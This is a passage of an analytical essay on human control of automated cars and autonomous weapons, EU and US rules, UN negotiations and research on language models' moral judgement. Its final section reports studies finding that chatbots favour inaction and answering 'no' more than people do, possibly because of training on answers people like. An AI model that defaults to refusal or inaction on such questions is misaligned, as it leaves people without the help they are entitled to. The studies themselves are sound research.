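On their account, a weapon that cannot obey the laws of war is still under meaningful human control if a commander knowingly uses it for an unlawful attack, because it tracks her bad reasons and she is plainly to blame. They accept this uncomfortable consequence and say that control is necessary but not sufficient for a system to be morally good. Their position is consistent, but it means that a government could satisfy both conditions for control and still kill civilians.

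### A car that monitors human reasons

*A Framework for Ethical Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles through Human Reasons-based Supervision* (Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues, 2025) turns the tracking condition into software. The program runs alongside a car's ordinary planner and scores the car's behaviour from the point of view of three groups. Drivers want to arrive quickly, cyclists want to be safe and comfortable, and policymakers want cars to stay in their lane. Each score runs from 0 to 1, and if any falls below 0.7, the planner has to look for a new path.

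A score stays at 1 until the car crosses a set limit and then falls exponentially. For the driver it is:

R = e^(−0.2 × (t − 10))

Here t is the number of seconds the car has spent within 12 metres of the cyclist, and the formula applies once t exceeds 10. The cyclist's score is the product of a distance part and a time part. The last column below follows from the formulas when each part is considered separately.

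| Score | Starts to fall when | Reaches 0.7 at |
|---|---|---|
| Driver | the car has been within 12 m of the cyclist for 10 s | 11.8 s |
| Cyclist, distance | the car comes within 8 m | 6.2 m |
| Cyclist, time | the car has been within 8 m for 5 s | 6.8 s |
| Policymaker | the car crosses the centre line | 1.8 m across |

Suryana and colleagues tested the program in one simulated scene, a car behind a slow cyclist on a narrow two-way road. Without the program, the car stayed behind the cyclist, repeatedly slowing down and speeding up, and took 35 seconds to reach its goal. The policymaker's score remained high, the cyclist's fluctuated downwards and the driver's fell to almost zero. With the program, the driver's score triggered a new plan after 11.5 seconds, slightly earlier than the published formula implies. The planner could then relax the rule against using the oncoming lane, so the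 car overtook the cyclist and arrived after 18 seconds. The cyclist's and policymaker's scores dropped during the pass, and all the scores returned to 1 afterwards.

The result shows that the program can interrupt a plan that serves one group at the expense of another. It also keeps a record that lets an inspector see which score fell and when. Because it evaluates the path, however that path was produced, it could in principle also check the output of a driving system trained by machine learning.

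Suryana and colleagues leave it to the planner to resolve conflicts between reasons, and acknowledge that a threshold cannot capture how a driver judges oncoming traffic or a hidden dip in the road. In their test, the driver's impatience led the car to break a traffic rule and pass close to the cyclist. People in the oncoming lane had no score, even though overtaking can put them in danger.

The formulas also respond weakly to the size of the passing gap, which may matter most to a cyclist. After correcting a reversed sign in the published formula, the distance part of her score is about 0.25 for a gap of 1 metre and about 0.27 for 1.5 metres. Both are far below 0.7, so the program flags almost any pass on a narrow road and barely distinguishes a frightening one from an acceptable one. Different constants would fix this, but somebody would have to choose them. Like the classifier that relied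 on snow, a program can respond reliably to a measurable substitute without capturing the concern it stands for.

### Three legal versions

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right has exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions authorised by law. Under the first two, the person can still demand human intervention, give their own view and contest the result. European data protection authorities advise that the human reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, so an operator who merely presses a button does not qualify. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that a credit score can itself count as such a decision if a lender draws strongly on it.

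A right to human intervention suits a refused loan, since the bank can reconsider, but it doesn't help a cyclist whom a driverless car has already hit. The right also may not cover her, because a car that registers her only as a cyclist may not be processing data about an identifiable person.

The EU's AI Act applies earlier, at the design stage. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Overseers must be able to understand a system's capacities and limits, watch for their own tendency to trust it too much, disregard its output and stop it. This comes close to meeting half of the tracing condition, because it covers what overseers understand about the machine but not whether they regard its actions as their responsibility. The obligation was due to apply from August 2026. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*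 (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amendment postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act does not apply directly to driverless cars or military drones. The Act excludes systems used only for military purposes, and it leaves cars to separate vehicle legislation. Lawmakers must take the Act's requirements into account when they write that legislation.

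The US Department of Defense sets American policy on armed drones in *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), a directive on autonomy in weapon systems first issued in 2012. Designers must leave commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but the directive does not require an operator to approve each target. It also calls for realistic testing. According to the department's summary, anyone who authorises or operates such a weapon must take appropriate care and follow the law of war.

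The 2023 wording stayed in place through 2025 but is now under revision. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, issued in June 2026, President Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and told it to review the text every year. No replacement appears to have been published by early October, a month after the deadline. Senators may write the existing phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment," into law before a replacement appears. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, a committee draft of the annual defence bill would require that standard and weapons that let commanders exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force."

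### Is the standard too vague to test?

Critics of the American wording complain that almost any arrangement could count as "appropriate". Human Rights Watch (2023) called the revised directive a missed opportunity to clarify ambiguities in the 2012 text. The Cove, an Australian Army website, describes three formulations among Australia's coalition partners, and Britain's is the equally flexible "context-appropriate human involvement". Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, points out that there is no agreement even on which weapons such rules cover. American officials have replied that the right amount of human judgement differs between weapons and settings, so a fixed level would be wrong for most of them. That justifies a flexible standard, but it doesn't justify failing to publish what the standard requires for a particular weapon.

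The philosophical version has a similar weakness. Tracking requires *sufficient* responsiveness to the *relevant* reasons of the *relevant* people, and most of the disagreement is about those words. A car that stays behind the cyclist responds to her wish for safety but not to its passenger's wish to arrive sooner. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven concede that people who accept the tracking condition can still disagree about whether a system meets it. In *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, Veluwenkamp (2022) found a further ambiguity in their account and tried to resolve it so that designers could use the account.

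Defenders answer by working out the details for one kind of machine at a time. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, in *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, did this for cars that switch between human and automated driving. They drew on an older model from traffic psychology that separates planning a journey, choosing a manoeuvre and handling the controls. For instance, it might be appropriate for the car to follow the passenger's reasons when choosing a route and the legislature's when overtaking. Suryana and colleagues went further and gave explicit numbers, which others can criticise.

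This is a good reply on tracking. Once people have named the reasons and set a threshold, a tester can change the scene and see whether the machine changes its behaviour. But naming the reasons and setting the threshold is the same work that legislators and regulators would do to settle the trade-offs in advance, so the theory of control cannot replace it. The position adds most on tracing, which can also be tested. A regulator could require a company to name the person responsible for a system, then ask her to predict what it will do in situations she has not seen before. If she is often wrong, she does not understand the system's capabilities well enough to satisfy the tracing condition.

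### The cost in speed

Human approval takes time. A car travelling at 54 km/h covers 75 metres while a remote supervisor spends five seconds working out what is happening. In war, a side that waits for human approval may lose to one that doesn't. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report from June 2026, describes a revised American targeting doctrine. The doctrine predicts a move towards "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and says that faster warfare "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". It also warns against relying too heavily on AI without human oversight, and a Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

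Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven answer that people can exercise control before the emergency. Airliners have collision avoidance systems that coordinate with other aircraft, and pilots normally defer to them when there is no time to think. A pilot can override the system, for example when the other pilot is obviously ignoring his own. Her main responsibility comes before the flight, when she must check that the equipment will let her do what she ought to do, or have someone else check it. If the engineers and inspectors she relies on failed at their work, responsibility for a crash may trace back to them. On this view, even Moor's car without an override could be under human control.

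The answer rebuts the claim that fast machines must escape human control, but keeping control still has drawbacks. Commanders need training, testers need time, and an army has to keep a weapon away from places where nobody can predict its behaviour. These requirements reduce military advantage, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven note that the appeal of speed may influence how much human judgement people consider acceptable. Asaro and others who want a human decision before each attack have to accept greater drawbacks. So do supporters of last-second human monitoring, because people who watch a reliable machine often notice its failures late.

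How much speed matters also depends on the machine. A ship's defences may have only seconds to stop an incoming missile, but a loitering drone can often circle for many minutes while someone examines the target. For such drones, radio jamming is often a stronger argument for autonomy than speed, since an operator can't approve an attack after losing the link. An army that requires approval can program the drone to abandon the attack when the link fails, but the army would then miss some legitimate targets and the enemy would have a reason to jam more.

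## Forbidding machines to decide whom to kill

An army that lets its drones keep attacking after the radio link fails has let them decide whom to kill, a decision that some people would never delegate. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account could permit a weapon that picks its own targets, as long as it responds to the right reasons and somebody understands it. Supporters of prohibition, by contrast, believe that a machine should not decide to kill a person even if it decides accurately and an officer will answer for the result.

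Many objections to autonomous weapons are about mistakes, which better engineering could reduce. Some philosophers and lawyers have looked for an objection that would hold even if the weapons never made mistakes. They have based their arguments on the dignity of the victim, the respect that enemies owe each other, and the reasons for which a person may kill. One useful way to test each argument is to consider what else it would prohibit. Most people accept artillery and driverless cars, while many think landmines are wrong, so an argument that rules out all three is probably too broad.

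### The argument from dignity

Christof Heyns, a South African lawyer, brought the argument to the UN Human Rights Council in 2013, when he was its investigator of unlawful killings. Machines, he wrote, "lack morality and mortality" and should not have power over human life. He wanted a person to make the decision to use lethal force and to live with its cost. Set out in steps, the argument is:

1. A human life has a worth that anyone deciding to end it must take into account.
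2. Only someone who understands what it means to die can do that.
3. A machine has no such understanding.
4. When an autonomous weapon selects a victim, nobody with that understanding has decided to kill this particular person.

The killing therefore violates the victim's dignity, even if the victim was a lawful target. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva organisation that promotes the laws of war, took a similar view in a 2018 paper on ethics. It held that how people come to be killed, including how the decision is made, matters as well as whether they are killed.

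In 2012 Peter Asaro, the philosopher who wants an operator to decide on each attack, made a legal argument against letting machines decide whom to kill. A criminal court must do more than reach accurate verdicts, because the accused has a right to be judged by people who can question a rule and see when it should not apply. Asaro thought that killing in war carries a comparable duty, which no army can pass to an automated process. The comparison works well for a police robot, or for a drone hunting a named suspect far from any battle. It works less well for fighting between armies, because the laws of war let soldiers kill enemy soldiers, even sleeping ones, without a hearing and simply for belonging to the other side.

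Anti-personnel landmines clearly violate dignity on this account, since a mine explodes under whoever steps on it. Supporters can accept that result, because around 160 states have banned such mines under a 1997 treaty. But those states acted mostly for other reasons. Mines kill children as readily as soldiers, and they stay in the ground for decades after a war.

Artillery is a harder case for the argument from dignity. Gunners who shell a wood at night do not know who is in it, and nobody there can appeal to their humanity, but they do understand that people will die. If dignity requires only that general understanding, a commander who sends a drone to search the same wood may meet the requirement too. If it requires someone to consider each victim, much of modern artillery and bombing violates it as well.

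Heyns's supporters can reply that the gunners at least chose which wood to shell and when, whereas a commander may not know where or when an autonomous weapon will strike. This difference is real, but it is a matter of degree. A drone that searches one wood for ten minutes differs little from a shell, while one that searches a province for a week differs greatly. The argument therefore supports limits on how far and how long a weapon may search better than it supports a complete ban.

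Ordinary driving does not violate dignity in this sense, because nobody sends out a car to kill. A car programmed to swerve into one pedestrian to save five comes closer to violating it, because its software would choose who dies without any understanding of death. Someone who accepts the dignity argument therefore has a reason to agree with the German commission that cars must not offset victims against one another.

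Others doubt that appeals to dignity are enough to justify a ban. Dieter Birnbacher argued in 2016 that autonomous weapons threaten dignity no more than other weapons with the same effects. Amanda Sharkey, a British computer scientist who opposes the weapons, concluded in 2019 that their opponents should not rely on dignity alone.

### Respect for an enemy

Robert Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University in Australia, tried to give the same intuition a stronger justification in *Robots and Respect* (2016). He thought the case for autonomous targeting in some restricted settings was stronger than most other critics had admitted.

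Sparrow's argument draws on *War and Massacre* (1972), in which the American philosopher Thomas Nagel held that people must treat an enemy as a person even when they attack him. Shooting back at a machine-gunner meets that requirement, but killing his children to distract him does not, because it uses them as a means of getting at him. Sparrow inferred that fighting within moral limits requires some relationship between the person who kills and the person who dies. A missile crew still has a minimal relationship with the people it kills, because somebody has judged that there are good grounds to attack them. Sparrow thought that if a robot chooses the victim, nobody has that relationship, and the army is treating its enemies rather like vermin.

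A critic can object that the relationship survives, because a commander who sends a drone against an armoured column has judged that she may attack its crews, much as a missile crew makes that judgment about its targets. Sparrow's answer relies partly on convention. Societies differ over what counts as disrespect, for example in the treatment of corpses, and many people feel that being killed by a robot is degrading. This appeal to convention makes the argument easier to believe but less durable, because much of the reason for banning autonomous drones would disappear if soldiers came to regard them as no worse than shells.

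The argument from respect fits most people's existing views fairly well. It allows artillery, because somebody chose the target, but counts against mines, because whoever lays one makes no judgement about the person who later treads on it. It gives almost no reason to oppose driverless cars, which involve no hostility towards anyone.

### Acting for the right reasons

The American philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser raised two objections to letting machines decide whom to kill in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* (2015). The first was a version of McDowell's claim that nobody can reduce moral judgement to rules. In the second, they assumed for the sake of argument that a machine could choose its targets as well as the best soldier.

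Suppose two soldiers kill only lawful targets. One believes that the war is just and the attack necessary. The other joined up because he wanted to kill people of the enemy's race. Most people would think an army has a reason not to send the racist, even though he would kill the same people. It therefore matters why someone kills. A machine doesn't kill for any reason, because it has no beliefs or concerns that could serve as reasons. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser concluded that its killings would be morally deficient in at least one respect, even if a conscientious soldier would have made the same choices.

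However, the racist has bad reasons, while the machine has none. A closer comparison is a sociopath who feels nothing about the people he kills. Part of the unease about sending him is surely that he might later do something terrible, but the machine is assumed to behave excellently. A bullet has no reasons either, so the objection works only if the machine itself makes the decision. If the machine is just a tool, the reasons that matter are the commander's, and those may be good.

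Oddly, the objection to machines deciding whom to kill applies to a landmine that could recognise a child and refrain from exploding, but not to an ordinary mine, which decides nothing. It is hard to believe that the first mine is worse in any way that should trouble an army.

The objection that autonomous weapons do not act for moral reasons also applies to driverless cars, which decide how much danger to impose on a cyclist. The natural defence is that cars rarely kill anyone and are not designed to, so a large gain in safety outweighs the defect. Anyone who accepts this defence for cars has to consider it for weapons too, since a weapon might spare enough civilians to outweigh the same defect.

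### Could robots behave better than soldiers?

Ronald Arkin, whose ethical governor would block unlawful attacks, thinks robots could spare civilians, mainly because a robot doesn't have to protect itself. Soldiers at a checkpoint may have a few seconds to decide whether an approaching car contains a bomb or a family, and if they wrongly hold fire, they die. A robot could let the car come close to find out.

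A robot would not take revenge for a friend's death. Arkin also expected it to be less likely than a person to misread new information to fit what it already expected. In 1988 the crew of the American cruiser Vincennes, who were expecting an attack, mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. Even Heyns accepted that robots would not act out of panic or spite, or commit rape.

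Arkin's evidence about human soldiers came from a US Army survey in Iraq in 2006, which covered more than 1,700 soldiers and marines. About one in ten admitted to mistreating civilians, for example by hitting them or needlessly damaging property. Only 47% of the soldiers and 38% of the marines agreed that civilians deserved dignity and respect. Respondents who reported high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to have mistreated someone.

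The survey is good evidence that soldiers misbehave and that anger contributes. It is weaker evidence in favor of autonomous weapons, because most of the admitted misconduct happened face to face, and an attack drone that doesn't search houses would prevent very little of it.

Emotions can also restrain soldiers. Some have refused to fire on civilians out of pity, and a commander planning a massacre has to allow for such refusals. She would not have to if her weapons were robots and her technicians had removed the governor's constraints. Arkin's argument is about crimes that soldiers commit against orders, and it is much weaker for crimes that their superiors want.

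The argument is serious within that limit. Arkin favoured a moratorium until robots could outperform soldiers, but opposed a permanent ban. If a robot would kill one civilian in a battle where soldiers would kill three, a ban for the sake of human dignity would lead to two more civilian deaths.

In *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2016), Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller defended autonomous weapons, but not simply by comparing the number of lives saved and lost. They accepted the constraint, found in much of just war theory, that an army may not protect its soldiers by sacrificing civilians' lives. They compared the weapons to other engineered products, such as bridges, which people use although a few will collapse, provided that somebody has set a strict enough tolerance for failure and the risk is fairly distributed. On this view, an autonomous weapon should be judged mainly by how it distributes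 risk. Roughly, it should not expose civilians to more danger than the soldiers it replaces would.

The figures in this example are invented, and give the deaths expected in a hundred similar attacks.

| Attacker | Own soldiers killed | Civilians killed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soldiers | 10 | 4 | 14 |
| Robot A | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| Robot B | 0 | 3 | 3 |

Robot A fails the test because it halves the number of deaths by moving danger from soldiers to civilians. Robot B passes, and Simpson and Müller believed that some real weapons would too, and that governments therefore had a duty to regulate how companies design and build them.

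This is probably the best defence of autonomous weapons, because it gives civilians what most of them would presumably care about most. But the table has no column for enemy soldiers. Heyns and Sparrow were concerned about them too, and a lower civilian death toll does not address that concern. An enemy soldier is a lawful target whether a person or a machine selects him, so he can object only to how the decision is made.

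### What is known about their use

Nobody can yet fill in such a table with real figures. Machines that select targets have existed for decades, but most were built to attack objects rather than people. The Phalanx gun on warships automatically shoots down incoming missiles, and Israel's Harpy, a loitering drone, attacks enemy radars.

The best-known report of an autonomous attack on people came in 2021, when a UN panel of experts described how government forces in Libya had pursued the retreating troops of Khalifa Haftar, a rebel commander, in 2020. The panel wrote that drones or autonomous weapons such as the Kargu-2, made by the Turkish company STM, had "hunted down and remotely engaged" the troops, and that the weapons were programmed to be able to attack without a data link to an operator. The panel did not establish that software had selected a target on that occasion or that anyone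 had died as a result, but many newspapers reported this as the first time a robot had chosen to kill someone. The phrase "remotely engaged" may even mean that a person was flying the weapon. STM's chief executive later said that an operator has to approve each attack.

In Ukraine, pilots steer most attack drones by video. Jamming often cuts the link as the drone descends towards its target, so both sides have added software for the final approach. The pilot marks a lorry on the screen, and the drone tracks its image and completes the attack by itself. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, reported in 2025 that such software could raise the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%. A drone that can only pursue a target chosen by a person is not an autonomous weapon.

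A few claims go further. The Ukrainian company Saker told *New Scientist* in 2023 that its drones had carried out a small number of attacks without human oversight, and Ukrainian intelligence has described Russia's V2U in similar terms. One claim comes from a manufacturer and the other from an enemy's intelligence service, and neither source released records that would let outsiders check who or what had chosen each target. Activists cited in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report, say that armies have in select instances used drones that strike independently, but have not yet deployed them widely.

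Very little is public about how much people were involved, and the Turkish broadcaster Anews notes that the available information does not always establish this for individual attacks. A video of a drone hitting a lorry looks the same whether a pilot or a program picked the lorry. The wreckage may contain a powerful processor, but that shows only what the drone could have done. Only the army's own logs would show how the target was chosen, and armies have good military and legal reasons to keep them secret.

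Published field data therefore can't test Arkin's claim. A fair test would need records of many attacks, showing whether a person or software chose the target, how many civilians were nearby and how many were hurt. It would also have to compare attacks in similar places, because an army may use its autonomous drones only in empty fields. Bondar's hit rates don't help, since a drone can reliably hit the wrong target.

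A UN commission of inquiry found in 2025 that Russian drone operators had deliberately hunted civilians in and around the city of Kherson, and that the killings were crimes against humanity. The operators were watching through cameras, which is evidence that a human decision does not by itself protect civilians. This gives Arkin only limited support, though, because commanders who tolerate such attacks are unlikely to give their robots stricter rules.

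### The expert group's text

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols cover mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any of them can block an agreement. In 2019 they adopted 11 guiding principles, one of which is that people must remain responsible for decisions about using weapons because nobody can transfer accountability to a machine.

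On 4 September 2026 the convention's expert group agreed on a longer text, a set of elements that a future instrument might contain. The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, presented it the following week. According to an automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, he said the text defines lethal autonomous weapons, affirms that the laws of war apply to them, and requires control and human judgement to ensure that their use is lawful. It also covers accountability and ways of reducing risk, which depend on users being able to understand a weapon's likely effects.

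The definition took years of argument. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from December, described a combination of weapons and other technology that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention. On the group's last day, in den Bosch explained that the decisive words were "is capable of". A United Nations transcript records that the group had rejected definitions based on what a weapon is designed for. He also distinguished between a particular enemy formation chosen by the attackers and a class of targets within which the weapon makes its own selection. The definition covers weapons that choose within a class.

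Under this definition, a drone that can either wait for approval or attack by itself counts as an autonomous weapon in both modes, so nobody has to work out from a video which mode its operator used. But the definition doesn't prohibit anything by itself, and Turkey stated for the record that the references to control do not require constant direct human control.

Several governments thought the group had given up too much to reach consensus. According to the United Nations transcript, Austria complained that a few delegations had made fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had disappeared. France listed unfinished questions, including how far a weapon may alter the limits of its own mission. Panama's delegate said the gaps included ethical considerations and guidance on how to apply human judgement in practice. By Panama's account, then, the text largely left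 out the moral arguments that had started the campaign for a ban.

### Why governments disagree

Russia told the same meeting that it saw no convincing arguments for new restrictions or prohibitions. It said that existing law applies in full and that human control is important, but that each state should decide what form that control takes. It also said that autonomous weapons have big advantages that could reduce harm under the laws of war. Arkin makes essentially the same claim, and Russia offered no figures for it either. Kommersant's *Машинальный ответ* reports that the Russian diplomat Konstantin Vorontsov repeated at the November conference that existing law needs no adaptation.

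Vadim Kozyulin, a researcher at the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy, gave Kommersant a fuller defence, arguing that armies must already distinguish soldiers from civilians and avoid excessive harm, however automated their weapons are. He warned that a hasty treaty could also cover highly automated systems that armies already have.

The American delegation praised the September text and asked for more time. It wanted to clarify how existing rules apply to these weapons, and when an army must conduct a new legal review of a weapon it has modified. It proposed several years of meetings with smaller technical groups, and voluntary exchanges about how states apply the rules. In early October the United States suggested five years of work towards a non-binding document. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* that the Pentagon set up an Autonomous Warfare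 Command in the same month.

The two governments are right that autonomous weapons are subject to existing law. But that law gives less guidance on how well a commander must understand a weapon before she launches it, or how long it may search for a target. If every state answers those questions for itself, as Russia proposes, others will have no common standard for judging its conduct. Saying that the present law applies also doesn't answer someone who believes that killing by machine is wrong in itself, because that person wants the law changed.

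Austria also wanted clarity. It called for a protocol to "draw the line between the acceptable and the unacceptable" and warned against a patchwork of national interpretations. South Africa thought that, after more than a decade, governments could hardly justify another round of discussion without negotiating. Amnesty International, the Stop Killer Robots campaign and Human Rights Watch (2026) jointly warned of unlawful killings, biased algorithms and weaker accountability, which would leave a responsibility gap. UN Secretary-General António Guterres called machines with the power to kill without human control "morally repugnant" in a statement quoted by WZDM, an American radio station.

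The ICRC wants to ban some autonomous weapons and restrict the rest. According to Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"*, it would prohibit weapons whose effects nobody can adequately predict or control, and weapons designed or used to attack human beings directly. In a working paper, the ICRC (2026) would limit the rest to targets that are military by nature, such as a tank but not a civilian lorry that an army had borrowed.

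Forbidding machines to target people, but not military equipment, is easier to justify by the risk to civilians than by dignity. A drone that targets a tank kills the crew with no more understanding than if it had targeted them directly. But a machine is much less likely to mistake a tractor for a tank than a farmer for a soldier. The proposal is a sensible compromise, and it would leave ships' defences and radar-hunting drones largely unaffected.

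### The Geneva conference

The UN General Assembly has voted repeatedly for tighter rules. It passed *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024) by 166 votes to 3 and a 2025 resolution of the same name by 164 to 6. On 29 October 2026 its disarmament committee approved another, which the ICRC described as a call by 163 states to negotiate an instrument. The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against it. China, one of nine states that abstained, has said it favours a binding instrument once conditions are ripe. These resolutions show where most governments stand, but they are not binding.

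The states in the convention met in Geneva from 16 November to decide whether to start negotiating. On the first morning, Russia blocked the agenda by objecting to the participation of observers, including the European Union and campaign groups, according to The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’*. Diplomats carried on in closed informal meetings. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiations on a protocol, and Stop Killer Robots counted more than 95 countries in favour of a treaty. LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026) lists Ukraine, despite its heavy reliance on drones, among the states that supported a protocol or would accept one.

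France proposed mixing binding and non-binding parts. According to Stanciuc, diplomats also told Politico that Britain, Israel, Japan, South Korea and Turkey had resisted binding rules along with the United States. Supporters of a treaty softened their demands in the last hours because they feared leaving with nothing.

The conference ended before dawn on 21 November. It instructed the expert group to "elaborate" an instrument over the next two years and to recommend in 2028 what legal form it should take, including whether it should be a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a significant achievement and said a binding instrument was still possible, Anews reported. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. Both descriptions are fair. The states had agreed for the first time to draft an instrument, but Russia and the United States had conceded nothing about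 its legal force and can still block a binding one in 2028.

Stop Killer Robots has suggested moving the negotiations to the General Assembly, which decides by vote. The campaign against landmines took a similar route in the 1990s, when governments tired of the convention's consensus rule wrote their own treaty outside it. The United States, Russia and China never joined that treaty. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states, all of which border Russia, announced they were leaving it.

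## How well trained systems judge moral questions

Supporters of a ban on autonomous targeting would want it even if machines chose targets perfectly. How well a machine judges matters to the other positions on delegation. Researchers have mostly tested language models, which learn from vast amounts of text to predict the next word, because moral questions are easy to put to them in writing. People often admire the models' answers, but a small change in a question's wording can reverse them. Some philosophers doubt that a trained machine makes judgments at all.

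### Delphi

In October 2021 the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle released Delphi, a program that gives a short moral verdict on any situation a user types in. It classed killing a bear as wrong, killing a bear to save a child as okay, and killing a bear to please a child as wrong. According to the original paper, *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021), the developers trained it on existing datasets containing 1.7 million judgements that crowdworkers had made about everyday situations. In *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (2025), Jiang, Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that these crowdworkers were mainly educated, white people in the United States, and compare their method to the philosopher John Rawls's 1951 proposal to collect people's judgements of particular cases and look for the values behind them.

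Delphi matched the crowdworkers' labels 92.8% of the time on situations that were not in its training data. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, scored 79.5%. The older GPT-3 scored 60.2%, or 82.8% when the researchers put sample answers in the prompt. A few samples are very unlikely to have improved GPT-3's moral judgment, so part of Delphi's lead probably came from having learned how these workers label situations.

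Delphi failed in several ways. Jiang and colleagues combined 38 human rights with 213 groups of people in statements such as "poor people have the right to own property", and Delphi rejected 1.3% of them. The rate was about 6% for groups defined by wealth or class. It fell to 0.2% overall when the statements said that people *should* have the right, so Delphi had partly learned how the world is rather than how it ought to be. Visitors to the public website soon got it to give racist and pro-genocidal answers, according to Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality*. The most worrying weakness for driving is in judging unlawful acts. Discover Magazine's *Ethical AI Matches Human Judgements in 90 per cent of Moral Dilemmas* quotes the developers' example that being in a hurry should never excuse running a red light.

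*A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) objects that much of the training data was not about morality. For example, when asked about drinking soy milk with a soy allergy, Delphi answered "It's bad", which is medical advice. The accuracy figure therefore covers manners and prudence as well as ethics. It also measures only how well Delphi predicts one group's opinions, so a program with a perfect score would reproduce all of that group's prejudices.

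Jiang and colleagues accept this and think learned judgements need correcting by principles. In one experiment they added training examples about social justice, which roughly halved the error rate on human rights. In another they broke a situation into parts, combined Delphi's verdict on each part with verdicts from ten written moral rules, and had a program find the answer that left the fewest contradictions. This method could keep a pleasant-sounding phrase such as "to achieve a greater good" from swaying the verdict on a proposal for genocide, but it brings back the problem of writing the rules.

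### Advice that people rate highly

Later language models learned to discuss moral questions without a special collection of moral examples, and people tend to like what they write. For *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 and 68 philosophy undergraduates whether ten acts were wrong and why. The acts included robbing a man at gunpoint and wearing a T-shirt to a funeral. They picked the best student answer for each act and paired it with GPT-4's first answer. A sample of 286 American adults then compared the two answers in each pair without knowing that a computer had written one of them.

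Participants agreed with GPT-4 more than with the student and rated its answers as more intelligent, fair, trustworthy and virtuous, although not more compassionate. The margin was modest, with a median of 1.4 for overall quality on a scale from −10 (preferring the student every time) to 10 (preferring GPT-4 every time). After learning that one answer in each pair came from a computer, 80% of participants picked it out more than half the time.

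*AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4o's advice with that of an expert, the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes an advice column for *The New York Times*. In the study, 900 people rated advice on 50 dilemmas, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*. They judged GPT-4o's advice more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's, and about equally nuanced.

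These ratings do not show that the advice was correct, because neither study could check it independently. Almost everyone agrees that armed robbery is wrong, so Aharoni's participants were mainly comparing explanations. A published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, attributes GPT-4's advantage to its style. The original data give this some support, since 70% of participants said that the computer's answers differed in word choice, and as many said they differed in length. The ratings do rule out gross failure, because most readers would notice clearly terrible advice. But they also suggest that readers would miss a subtle mistake in well-written advice, and Aharoni and colleagues warn that people may accept harmful guidance uncritically.

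### How wording changes the answer

Researchers can test moral judgement by rephrasing a question and checking whether the verdict changes. They do not need to agree on the correct answer first, because a judge who reverses a verdict when only the wording has changed is unreliable, whichever verdict is right.

Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, compared GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1 with samples of 285 to 491 people. The models usually endorsed inaction, showing a stronger omission bias than the people. On questions about helping others, 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* reports that people chose to help about half the time, whether or not helping meant changing course. The models also chose to help about half the time when helping meant changing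 course, but 99.25% of the time when it meant carrying on as before.

Most of the models also tended to answer "no". Suppose your roommate has a serious problem while you are on an important call. A model might answer "no" both when you ask whether to leave the call and when you ask whether to stay on it. In dilemmas adapted from an internet forum, reversing the question shifted people's answers by 4.6 percentage points on average and the models' answers by 9.8 to 33.7 points.

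The biases probably come from the training that turns a language model into a chatbot. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) describes a comparison of three versions of Llama 3.1. The chatbot version had both biases, but the version without this extra training and a version that researchers had trained on data from psychology experiments had neither. Rewarding answers people like may teach a machine to favour inaction, and this comparison is better evidence of that than the Ethical Decision Head was, because the three versions started from the same model.

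*The yes-no bias of large language models reflects answer order and wording* (2026) disputes part of this interpretation, arguing that the moral judgement underneath does not shift. It models the probability of an answer as:

P = σ((θ ± m) / s)

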